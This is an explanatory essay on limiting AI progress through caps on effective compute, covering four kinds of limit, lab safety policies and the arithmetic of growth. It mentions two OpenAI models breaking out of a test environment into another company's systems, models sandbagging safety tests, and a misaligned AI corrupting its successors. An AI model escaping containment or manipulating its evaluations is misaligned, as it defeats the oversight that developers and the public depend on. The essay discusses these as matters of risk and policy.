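# Limiting AI progress per model generation, per year or in total

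## Effective compute, model generations and four kinds of limit

Several proposals would slow the development of artificial intelligence by limiting how powerful AI models may become, or how fast. They express these limits in effective compute, a measure that combines the computation used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. A limit can take four forms: a maximum increase from one model to the next, a maximum increase per year, a fixed maximum level, or a maximum on the total computation a developer uses over some period.

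The idea gained unusual backers in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The frontier here means the most capable models in existence. The signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, a vice president for AI safety at Google. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 names on the list by 2 August.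 OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The statement contains no multiple, yearly rate, maximum level or budget, and its signers expressed no preference among these four forms. They also did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Because the choice was so open, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, spent the following week drafting alternatives. Its *How to pace the US frontier* lists four: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, a minimum age in months for models that assist AI research, and a maximum level of estimated risk. A pause amounts to a ceiling at today's level. None of these four proposals limits the size of the step from one model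 to the next.

Pressure for some kind of limit continued in September. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published.

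### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More training compute tends to give a better model, as do better algorithms and data, which let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses a graph to explain how these combine. Performance is a line that rises with training compute, and a better method shifts the line to the left because each level of performance takes fewer operations. The size of that shift is the efficiency gain, and effective compute is the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute.

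Suppose a lab used 100 units of computation to train its current model. It uses 300 units to train its next model, with methods that are three times as efficient. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 900 units, so the new model has nine times the effective compute of the current one.

These factors of three come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, where they illustrate a year of ordinary progress. The policy also discusses "double the rate of progress", which would mean growth of 81 times in a year, not 18, because doubling the pace fits two years of growth into one (9 × 9 = 81).

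An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a tenfold increase, and the number of OOMs in any increase is its base-10 logarithm. A threefold increase is 0.48 OOMs, a ninefold increase is 0.95 and an 81-fold increase is 1.91. Using OOMs makes the calculations easier, because multiplying factors becomes adding OOMs, and doubling the pace doubles the OOMs per year. The doubling time in years is 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) divided by the OOMs per year.

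Experiments also support counting in multiples. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in small language models, error falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.093 after subtracting the error that no model can remove. At that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the removable error by roughly 19 percent, whether the lab starts from a small model or a large one. Adding a fixed amount of compute, by contrast, reduces error far less for a large model than for a small one.

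The table converts between the three ways of stating growth. The figures for chips and training runs come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Growth in a year | OOMs a year | Doubling time | Where the figure arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years | AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 |
| 1.58× | 0.20 | 1.5 years | The target of one proposed yearly limit |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter |
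| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 |
| 9× | 0.95 | 3.8 months | Anthropic's illustration of ordinary progress |
| 81× | 1.91 | 1.9 months | The same pace doubled |

The growth rate of effective compute is much less certain than the table may suggest, because efficiency gains are hard to observe. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. Combined with 5× a year growth in training compute, that gives about 50× a year, or 1.7 OOMs, with a range of 1.0 to 2.4 OOMs from the uncertainty in efficiency alone.

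This multiplication is only approximate. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements in one model, they measured a gain of 7.9×, while the product of the separate gains would have been 21.7×. They also found that some innovations save more computation in larger models, so the measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. Their example is a series of ever larger transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, all with the same efficient design. The efficiency gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an older type of network, but stays at 2× when measured against plain transformers. The 63 percent figure deserves little trust, because the experiments were small and the extrapolation to frontier scale covers several orders of magnitude. The dependence on the starting point is more reliable, because it follows whenever an innovation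 helps large models more than small ones.

A rule that limits effective compute therefore has to name an earlier model as the baseline and a set of tests for comparing new models with it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, did roughly this. It defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what would have come from training the baseline model with K times as much compute. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and kept the option of switching to another metric.

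### What counts as a generation

A model generation is a model that a rule treats as new and compares with an earlier one. Companies' version numbers are a poor guide to which models should count as new. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole number in its GPT series. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* argues that OpenAI used one name, o3, for two different models a few months apart. A company may also announce "a new generation of intelligence", as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does, for reasons that have little to do with how much the model differs from the last one.

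A new training run from scratch is the clearest case of a new generation. Developers pre-train a model on a very large body of data, then post-train it to make it useful. They can also post-train an old pre-trained model again with better methods. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the post-training techniques that appeared around September 2024 let a developer match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. A lab that applied such techniques to an existing model could improve it by as much as a generation without a new pre-training run.

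The EU's definition of a new AI model would leave a large loophole in a limit on steps between generations, because a developer that kept training one model would never produce a second. Under the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that this test applies only to such outside companies. Further training by the original developer, however extensive, counts as part of the same model's life. The Commission wrote this definition to settle who must do which paperwork, and it may work well for that purpose.

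A limit per generation also has to specify whether checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, count as generations. Each checkpoint is a working model, usually a little better than the last, so if they all count, no step is ever large. If only the finished model counts, the developer may have a very capable system for weeks before the rule applies to it.

Finally, some models are never released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reported that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule that counted only released models would not have covered the prototype. It would also let a lab advance several steps in private and reveal only the last. Anthropic's current policy covers internal models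 for similar reasons. The company promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed.

### The four limits, applied to one lab

Larch is an invented lab whose best model took 100 units of computation and, measured against today's methods, has an effective compute of 100. Over the coming year, Larch plans to build the successor described earlier, using 300 units of computation and methods three times as good, for an effective compute of 900. It also expects to use 200 units on experiments that year.

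A ratio cap limits how many times more effective compute a new model may have than its baseline model:

new ≤ r × baseline

With r = 4, Larch may train a model of up to 400, so it must cut its planned 900 by more than half. The limit is the same whether Larch trains the model in February or in December. If the 400 model then counts as the next baseline under the rule, Larch may train the full 900 model as a second step.

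Under a rate cap the calendar is what matters. It limits growth in effective compute per unit of time, so that after t years

E(t) ≤ E(0) × g^t

where E(0) is the level at the start and g the growth allowed per year. At 0.2 OOMs a year, g is 1.58. Larch may reach 158 after one year and 251 after two, and it has to wait almost five years for its 900 model. It can divide that growth among as many models as it likes.

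A ceiling is a fixed level that no model may exceed, whatever the date and whatever came before it:

E ≤ M

If M is 500, Larch can go from 100 to 500 in one step as soon as it has the chips. It then cannot go above 500 until the ceiling is raised.

A cumulative budget limits the total computation that Larch may spend over a stated period, adding up all its training runs and experiments:

C1 + C2 + … + Cn ≤ B

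Larch plans to use 500 units of computation in the year, so it must cut 100 to stay within a budget of 400. It could shrink the training run from 300 units to 200, which at threefold efficiency gives an effective compute of 600. Or it could halve its experiments and train the model with an effective compute of 900 as planned, if half the experiments are still enough to find the better methods. The budget limits operations, so a gain in efficiency doesn't count against it.

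### Caps and triggers

All four limits in the Larch example are caps, which forbid growth beyond a number. Many rules with similar numbers are triggers, which require a developer to do something, typically run tests, and then allow it to continue.

Under the AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may keep training past this threshold, and may argue that the model poses no such risks despite its size.

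Anthropic has used other kinds of trigger. Its 2025 policy used a ratio, requiring full testing once a model had four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model. The 81-fold example comes from a trigger based on speed in its current policy. If Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause, the policy calls for stronger safeguards and a strong argument that the risks are under control, but it doesn't set a maximum pace.

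A trigger can become a cap when the developer must act on the test result. In its 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic committed that if a model needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, it would not train any other model of equal or greater effective compute. It would also pause any run already under way that reached that level. The pause would last until the security was in place, so its length depended on how fast Anthropic could build it, not on a multiple or date fixed in advance.

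## The case for limiting each generation's step over the last

The safety case for a ratio cap starts from the fact that a developer that tests one model thoroughly also learns something about the next, and learns more if the next is only slightly stronger. A lab that knows how its current model behaves and which safeguards work on it can reasonably expect much of that knowledge to hold for a model with four times the effective compute, but it would be guessing about a model with a hundred times as much.

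### Tests with a margin

Nobody knows in advance the level of effective compute at which models might gain a dangerous ability. A lab can still look for easier tasks that a model will master some way before it reaches that level, and treat success on them as an alarm. In its May 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind planned tests that it was confident a model would pass before its effective compute came within a factor of six of a dangerous level. It aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute.

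Suppose Larch, the invented lab whose model is at 100, runs such tests and the model fails them. If the tests are sound, D is above 600. Larch can then train a model of up to 600 without reaching the dangerous ability, but the tests don't show whether the 900 model it is planning would reach it.

A cap on how much effective compute can grow from one model to the next can keep a developer from passing the danger threshold without warning. Suppose models become dangerous at effective compute D, each model can have at most r times the effective compute of the last, and an alarm goes off by the time a model reaches D/r. A model that sets off no alarm is then below D/r, so its successor must be below D. Without a cap, no margin between the alarm and D is certain to be wide enough.

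A smaller r also allows a narrower margin, and so fewer false alarms. At r = 6, the alarm may go off when a model is still a factor of six below the danger threshold, and the lab then has to hold back or heavily protect a model that may be harmless. Anthropic anticipated a similar problem in its 2025 policy, warning of a possibly "substantial period" in which it could not show that its models were close to a danger threshold but could not rule the danger out either. Smaller steps require more testing, since a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings but only 1.3 sixfold steps.

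Smaller steps also let developers reuse more of their safeguards. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on severe risks, OpenAI expected that most releases might need few safeguards beyond those it had already built and tested for earlier ones. That seems plausible when a new model is only modestly stronger, but less so after a large jump, because a much stronger model may get around controls that its predecessor couldn't.

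### Meeting weaker versions first

Small steps also give people outside the lab a chance to learn. A model that helps amateurs break into badly protected computers does harm, but it gives companies a reason to improve their defences before a later model can break into well-protected ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on AI systems that help to build their successors, warns that larger jumps per release would remove this chance to learn from models of intermediate power.

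The essay's list of possible restrictions includes limits on capability growth per month and enforced pauses at particular levels, but no limit per release. This may be because learning takes time. Companies can need months to repair their systems, and legislatures usually need longer, but a ratio cap on its own would let a lab release the next model a week later.

OpenAI made a related argument in 2023 for releasing its models gradually. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's first such policy, quotes OpenAI as saying that safety work must "continue learning through iterative deployment" to keep pace. Small steps help in this way only if the lab releases the intermediate models, or at least tells outsiders what went wrong with them.

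Small steps give researchers a chance to repair a fault while the model that has it can do only limited damage. If a model sometimes deceives its users, for example, they can study the deception and change the training before they build a model that deceives more skilfully. But they have to notice the fault first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every later system. A ratio cap wouldn't prevent that, but it would put more models between the first corrupted one and a very dangerous one, giving researchers more chances to catch the problem.

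### A rule tied to an event

A ratio cap applies when a training run reaches a set multiple of the baseline. It needs only measurements of two models, whereas a rate cap requires someone to decide beforehand how fast AI ought to progress. The speed-based trigger in Anthropic's current policy requires a different judgment about pace, because the company has to judge how fast it would have expected progress to be without automation.

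A per-generation cap is robust to bad forecasts. Epoch AI's range for yearly efficiency gains is so wide that a regulator might set quite different yearly limits depending on which end was right, but the argument for a fourfold step from a tested model is much the same at both ends.

A developer can also track during training how far a model has moved beyond the last one. In 2025 Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, using data related to the dangers it tested for, such as coding and science. It had no good metric for later gains from fine-tuning, better prompting and tools, so it required full testing once six months' worth of them had accumulated, regardless of how much effective compute had grown. Google DeepMind used three months of fine-tuning. A ratio cap would probably need a similar fallback, and so would depend partly on the calendar.

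### The multiples that companies have used

No leading lab has adopted a general ratio cap. The closest equivalents are the multiples at which three of them promised to retest their models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the smallest multiple, calling for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, including during training. The table also shows how long a lab would take to reach each multiple if growth were 9× a year, Anthropic's illustration of ordinary progress, or 50× a year, the rate that follows from Epoch AI's best guesses.

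| Policy | Multiple | Other reason to test | Time at 9× a year | Time at 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2× | A major algorithmic breakthrough | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× | Three months of fine-tuning progress | 9.8 months | 5.5 months |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 4× | Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements | 7.6 months | 4.3 months |

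At 9× a year, a lab continually improving its models would reach the time limits of Google DeepMind and Anthropic before it reached their multiples. At 50× a year, it would reach Anthropic's multiple before Anthropic's time limit.

Anthropic used the last fully tested model as its baseline, so three successive increases of 1.6× would together reach the trigger (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 = 4.1), though none would come close alone. A ratio cap could use the same baseline to stop a lab from avoiding tests by dividing one large step into many small ones. Below the trigger, Anthropic's policy required no further testing, although the executive responsible for the policy could order a full assessment at any time.

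In that assessment, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the main ways a model could cause catastrophe. It also had to test versions of the model without the safety training that might hide dangerous abilities. It then had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training and better techniques before the next assessment. If it could not show that the model was far enough below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

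A footnote in the policy came closest to a cap. When an assessment showed that a model was barely below a threshold, the same executive could limit further training to less than the default fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. This would have limited the next step, but it was optional and temporary.

All three companies have since dropped their multiples. In April 2025 OpenAI switched to testing every frontier model it planned to release, and any agent that substantially advanced the frontier, even if only its own staff would use it. It said advances in reasoning let it release better models more often and with less training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. A multiple that developers track mainly during pre-training is a poor guide to progress when much of the improvement comes after pre-training.

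Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if capabilities have grown materially and the growth could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. In addition to its regular reports, Anthropic now publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

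The companies replaced the multiples with their own judgement of how much a model had changed. This is stronger evidence that steps are hard to measure than that the reasoning for small steps is wrong. Google DeepMind still sets its alarms to go off if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. It says it may test more often if "the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". Without a fixed step, the company has to forecast progress to decide how large that buffer should be, and a ratio cap would remove much of the need for forecasting.

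Competition also makes it harder for a lab to cap its own steps. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to keep its models' risk acceptable regardless of what other companies did. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If only one lab adopted a ratio cap, it would face the same problem whenever the cap held it back.

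### What a step of a given size buys

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a rough way to translate these multiples into ability. It compares the progress of AI models with the differences between people in a profession, measured in standard deviations. Someone one standard deviation above the median is better than about 84 percent of the profession, and someone two above is better than about 98 percent.

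Redwood Research estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 1.2 standard deviations, and also lets the developer run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed. But it describes its actual view as a bit above one standard deviation "with huge error bars", and calls the whole analysis speculative.

Much of the supporting evidence comes from exams. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on AP calculus. Redwood Research estimates the gap between the two models at 10 to 30 times in effective compute. OpenAI's later reasoning models improved by about one standard deviation in programming contests and on a mathematics competition from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. Each of those steps was probably around a tenfold increase in effective compute.

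Two other comparisons give much larger numbers. People with bigger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests. One standard deviation in brain size, about 12 percent in volume, goes with roughly 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 20 such steps, which would be worth 6 standard deviations of IQ. If brain size corresponds to model size rather than training compute, the figure for a tenfold increase in compute falls to about 3, because developers also use more data for larger models.

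The other comparison comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to beyond the best, which suggests around 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. Redwood Research gives these figures less weight, noting that comparing two moments in a single run can exaggerate the pace and that Go programs actually took longer to pass through the human range.

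If each tenfold increase in effective compute improves performance by 1.2 standard deviations, a doubling adds 0.36, a fourfold step 0.72 and a sixfold step 0.93. In a profession of two million people, the fourfold step would lift a median performer from rank 1,000,000 to about 470,000. If each tenfold increase instead adds 6 standard deviations, the same step would add 3.6 and lift the median performer to about rank 320. A regulator that limited each generation to a fourfold step (r = 4) would not know where the result would fall between a useful improvement and a transformation.

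The uncertainty matters most for models already better than people. Redwood Research thinks that AI systems about 6 standard deviations above the human range, running fast and in very large numbers, would probably be uncontrollable with ordinary methods. It thinks developers might just barely keep control at 4 standard deviations, with tight limits on speed and numbers and a great deal of human auditing. The two cases differ in more than ability, so the comparison is loose. At the central estimate, it would take nearly three fourfold steps to cross the gap of 2 standard deviations, which would give a lab some warning. If ability instead rose by 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, one fourfold step would more than cross it.

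### When a small step crosses a threshold

A ratio cap limits how far a lab can overshoot a dangerous level D, but it doesn't prevent the lab from reaching D. If a model is below D, its successor must be below r × D, where r is the largest ratio the cap allows. With r = 4, the first model to cross the threshold is below 4D. This limit is valuable if the danger grows with the size of the jump, or if a model slightly past the threshold can do only slightly more harm. It is much less valuable if the threshold marks a sudden change in what people can do with the model.

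Smooth progress can still produce sudden changes. Suppose an attack has 20 stages and fails if any one of them does. A model with a 90 percent chance of success at each stage completes the whole attack 12 percent of the time. If its chance at each stage rises to 95 percent, it completes the attack 36 percent of the time. A gain in average ability can also hide a large gain in one skill. Redwood Research expects that a model that rivals experts overall may be far better than them at some parts of their work.

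In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported that after a few days of tests, it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical, the most serious cybersecurity level in its framework. It had rated earlier models High, one level below. A Critical model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tightened security, extended its monitoring to Astra's training and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

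A lab may learn that a step is dangerous only after it has the model, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI was still strengthening the controls around the model when it reached its conclusion. It gave no figure for Astra's effective compute, so the case can't show how small a dangerous step may be.

Supporters of a ratio cap can answer that the alarms should have gone off one step earlier, and that a lab should take smaller steps as it nears a threshold. Both answers depend on finding easier tasks that models reliably master before they gain the dangerous ability. For example, under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out a model's ability to automate AI research by showing that the model could not yet do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks on its own.

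For abilities that appear abruptly, a lab may find no such task. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* raises this objection to the company's early approach. It acknowledges big advantages in learning from each release, but warns that developers may fail to anticipate what comes next exactly when progress is discontinuous. Even a good test can miss part of the danger, because people find better ways to use a model after its release. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a cautious lab would widen its margin to allow for this.

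A wider margin doesn't help if the model can manipulate the test. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use, as an ability to watch for. A model might gain this ability even in a small step. If it does, failing a test no longer shows that the model is below D/r, and the lab can't infer that a successor within the cap is safe until it finds a test the model can't manipulate.

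## Why a limit on each step does not bound total progress

A ratio cap limits the size of each step but not the number of steps. If a lab starts with a model of effective compute E(0), and each new model may have at most r times the effective compute of the one before, then after n generations

E(n) ≤ r × r × … × r × E(0) = r^n × E(0)

For any r above 1, r^n eventually exceeds every finite level. A regulator who wants to know how far AI may advance by a certain date therefore has to know how many generations there will be by then, and the cap doesn't limit that number. The table shows this for r = 4.

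| Time between generations | Generations in a year | Growth the cap permits in a year | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 4× | 0.6 |
| 6 months | 2 | 16× | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 4 | 256× | 2.4 |
| 1 month | 12 | About 17 million× | 7.2 |

These are not forecasts, because a lab also needs the chips and ideas for each step. Its actual growth is the smaller of what the cap permits and what the lab can manage. Anthropic illustrates ordinary progress with growth of 9× a year. A fourfold cap on each step would limit a lab with one new model a year to 4×. With two new models a year, the lab could still reach 9× in two threefold steps, both within the cap.

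A lab whose progress speeds up can also stay under the limit by releasing models more often. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a lab that had been improving its models 9× a year doubled its pace, it would make two years' progress in one, or 81×. Its half-yearly models would then each be nine times as strong as the last, and a fourfold cap would block them. But if the lab released models quarterly instead, each would be only three times as strong as the last, and the lab would keep the whole acceleration.

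### Intervals that keep shrinking

If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the first n generations take 24 × (1 − 1/2^n) months, which is always less than 24. Under a fourfold cap per generation, effective compute could reach 4 times its starting level after 12 months, 16 times after 18 and 64 times after 21. The tenth generation could bring it to about a million times its starting level, about 17 hours before the end of the 24 months. Infinitely many generations fit into the 24 months, so the cap does not limit total growth in that period.

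The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar pattern in 1985, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts. If AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, they also double their own speed, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year.

The essay proves that growth in discrete steps can become infinite in finite time only if two conditions hold. The intervals between steps must shrink so fast that their sum is finite (the Zeno condition), and capability must grow without bound as the steps accumulate. The second condition is easy to meet, because adding the same small amount at every step is enough, and a lab that takes the full step under any fixed ratio cap adds far more than that. So a ratio cap limits the size of the steps, which hardly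 matters here, but not the time between them.

A cap on each step could prevent infinite growth if the permitted ratio shrank fast enough. With limits of 4, then 2, then 1.41, each the square root of the last, the total could never pass 16 times the starting level. But this is just a complicated way to set a limit on total progress.

Intervals can also shrink too slowly to meet the Zeno condition. If the nth interval lasts 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. This is not very reassuring, since 82 of them fit into the first five years, and 82 fourfold steps come to about 49 OOMs.

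*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that real intervals are very unlikely to shrink towards zero, because improving AI involves several processes with very different durations. An AI system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better pre-training takes months and a new kind of chip-making machine takes decades. According to the essay, the fastest processes would probably run out of improvements soon if the slower ones did not advance.

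If every generation takes at least some minimum time, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time. It can still be exponential, at a rate that depends on the minimum. With a minimum of one month and r = 4, the cap permits growth of 17 million times a year, as in the table above.

If there is a minimum time between generations, capping the ratio by which each one can multiply capability keeps growth at most exponential. Without the cap, each generation could multiply capability by more than the last, so growth could be faster than exponential. In one of the essay's examples, each generation adds the square of the current level, so a lab that starts at 10 goes to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million. A fourfold cap would hold the same three generations to 40, 160 and 640.

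### Why a smaller multiple does not help by itself

Lowering r increases the number of steps a lab needs but does not limit its total gain. A total gain of G takes ln G / ln r steps, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. A 1,000-fold gain therefore takes 5 steps at 4×, 10 steps at 2× and 73 steps at 1.1×. To achieve it within a year, a lab would need a new generation every 73, 36 or 5 days, respectively. If generations cost nothing, a lab limited to 1.1× per step could reach the 1,000-fold gain as soon as one limited to 4×.

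Two doublings give the same result as one fourfold step, so splitting a step adds no growth by itself. Splitting helps a lab only because the cap forbids the single larger step. By taking enough permitted steps, the lab can reach any total under any r above 1.

Larch could get around a fourfold cap with little extra work. The cap would limit its next model to an effective compute of 400, but it has planned one of 900. Suppose that the training run, which uses 300 units of computation at threefold efficiency, takes 90 days at a steady rate, and that the rule counts every checkpoint as a model. Around day 40, Larch has used 133 units and has a checkpoint with an effective compute of about 400. It registers this checkpoint as a new generation and continues training to 900, which is only 2.25 times higher. It finishes the planned model on day 90, as originally scheduled, with only some added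 paperwork.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to increase training compute only incrementally, for example by no more than three times per increment, and to test after each one. A hundredfold increase, which OpenAI once made with each whole-number GPT release, would take five increments. At the recent trend of 5× a year, a developer would reach a new increment about every eight months. But the guidance would allow a developer with enough chips to complete all five in a month, provided it tested each model.

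The profile's stated purpose is to find emergent properties, meaning abilities and faults that nobody predicted from smaller models, so it makes sense to limit the size of each increase without specifying a date. The cap counts only computation, so gains from better algorithms come on top of the threefold increase.

### How delay limits growth

The result changes if every step holds up the next one. Let d be the shortest delay that each step imposes before the lab can complete another. In a period t the lab can then take at most t/d steps, so

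E(t) ≤ r^(t/d) × E(0)

If the rule allows the first step immediately, there is one extra factor of r, which matters little over a long period. Taking logarithms gives a maximum continuous growth rate of (ln r)/d. As the delay d approaches zero, this maximum goes to infinity for any r above 1, so a ratio cap with no delay does not limit growth. With a delay, lowering r does slow growth. Halving ln r, for example by lowering the cap from 4× to 2×, has the same effect as doubling the delay.

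*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the same arithmetic for doubling times. A process that doubles capability every second grows as fast as one that quadruples it every two seconds. Under a fourfold cap per generation, effective compute takes at least half the time between generations to double.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, The Straits Times reported, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. For illustration, the next table treats each of these waits as a full delay between steps and gives the average yearly growth that each combination would permit over a long period.

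| Delay per step | r = 1.1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12× | 70 million× | 5 quadrillion× |
| 60 days | 1.8× | 68× | 4,600× |
| 90 days | 1.5× | 17× | 280× |

Anthropic's wait is a weaker restriction than the table assumes. The new model cannot be used for research for 14 days, but people and older models keep working. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They attribute these short delays to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

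Waiting periods for successive models can also overlap. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor, then test the checkpoint for a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything else. The developer may continue training during the wait. If the wait were 60 days, a lab that filed a checkpoint every week could still start using a new one every week, each 60 days later than it would have without the rule.

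annawang considered making the wait block further training as well, and decided against it. Developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and improved algorithms would pile up unused during the delay. These are reasonable objections, but without such a block the wait is not a d in the formula. The limit of (ln r)/d holds only if the delays run one after another.

Anthropic came closer to such a delay when it postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because that held up the new generation itself. But the delay was voluntary and applied to one model.

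### Which model to measure from

The effect of a ratio cap also depends on the baseline model. Larch could increase effective compute by 1.5× at a time, from 100 to 150, 225, 338 and 506. Each step is well below a fourfold limit. The table illustrates what happens to the 506 model under three baselines.

| Baseline model | Limit once Larch has reached 338 | The 506 model |
|---|---|---|
| The immediate predecessor | 1,350 | Larch may train it |
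| The last assessed model, here the first | 400, until Larch assesses a newer model | Larch may train it after assessing the 338 model |
| A fixed reference, here the first model | 400, permanently | Larch may not train it |

Measuring from the immediate predecessor makes the cap easiest to avoid, because every small step resets the limit.

If each new model is compared with the last assessed one, small steps add up until the lab has to run a test. Anthropic used this baseline for its 2025 testing trigger. annawang's proposal uses a similar baseline, the last model to complete its wait, so a string of untested checkpoints can't move it. A family of models falls under the rule as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than that baseline model. The rule also sets an absolute minimum level of capability to exempt harmless models.

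This baseline ensures a test for roughly every fourfold increase in effective compute, but it doesn't limit how often the tests occur. A lab whose effective compute grew a millionfold in a year would need only ten tests, and the rule would allow that growth if the lab could run them all within the year.

Testing time could act as the delay, but only if the rule sets a minimum and makes the lab wait for the result. Anthropic aimed to finish its full assessments within about a month of reaching the trigger, so an assessment completed in three days would have met that target.

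Requiring tests on a schedule doesn't necessarily limit total progress either. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build human-level AI, suggests tests and risk reports at regular intervals, such as every quarter, as well as after every set increase in effective compute. The quarterly tests could catch improvements that the effective compute measure misses. But they only set a minimum number of tests, so a lab could still take as many steps between them as it had time for.

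A limit measured from a fixed reference does bound total progress. If no model may exceed four times the effective compute of one named model, splitting the increase into smaller steps doesn't raise the total allowed. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something like this in November 2026, though in a different unit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal as one in which labs would adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Pre-training loss measures how well a model compresses text before any further training, and lower is better. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

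A lab can't exceed such a limit by taking small steps. It may be able to avoid the limit by improving the model in post-training, since, as Kaplan notes, pre-training loss doesn't depend on post-training. Those improvements would have to count against one of the other measurements.

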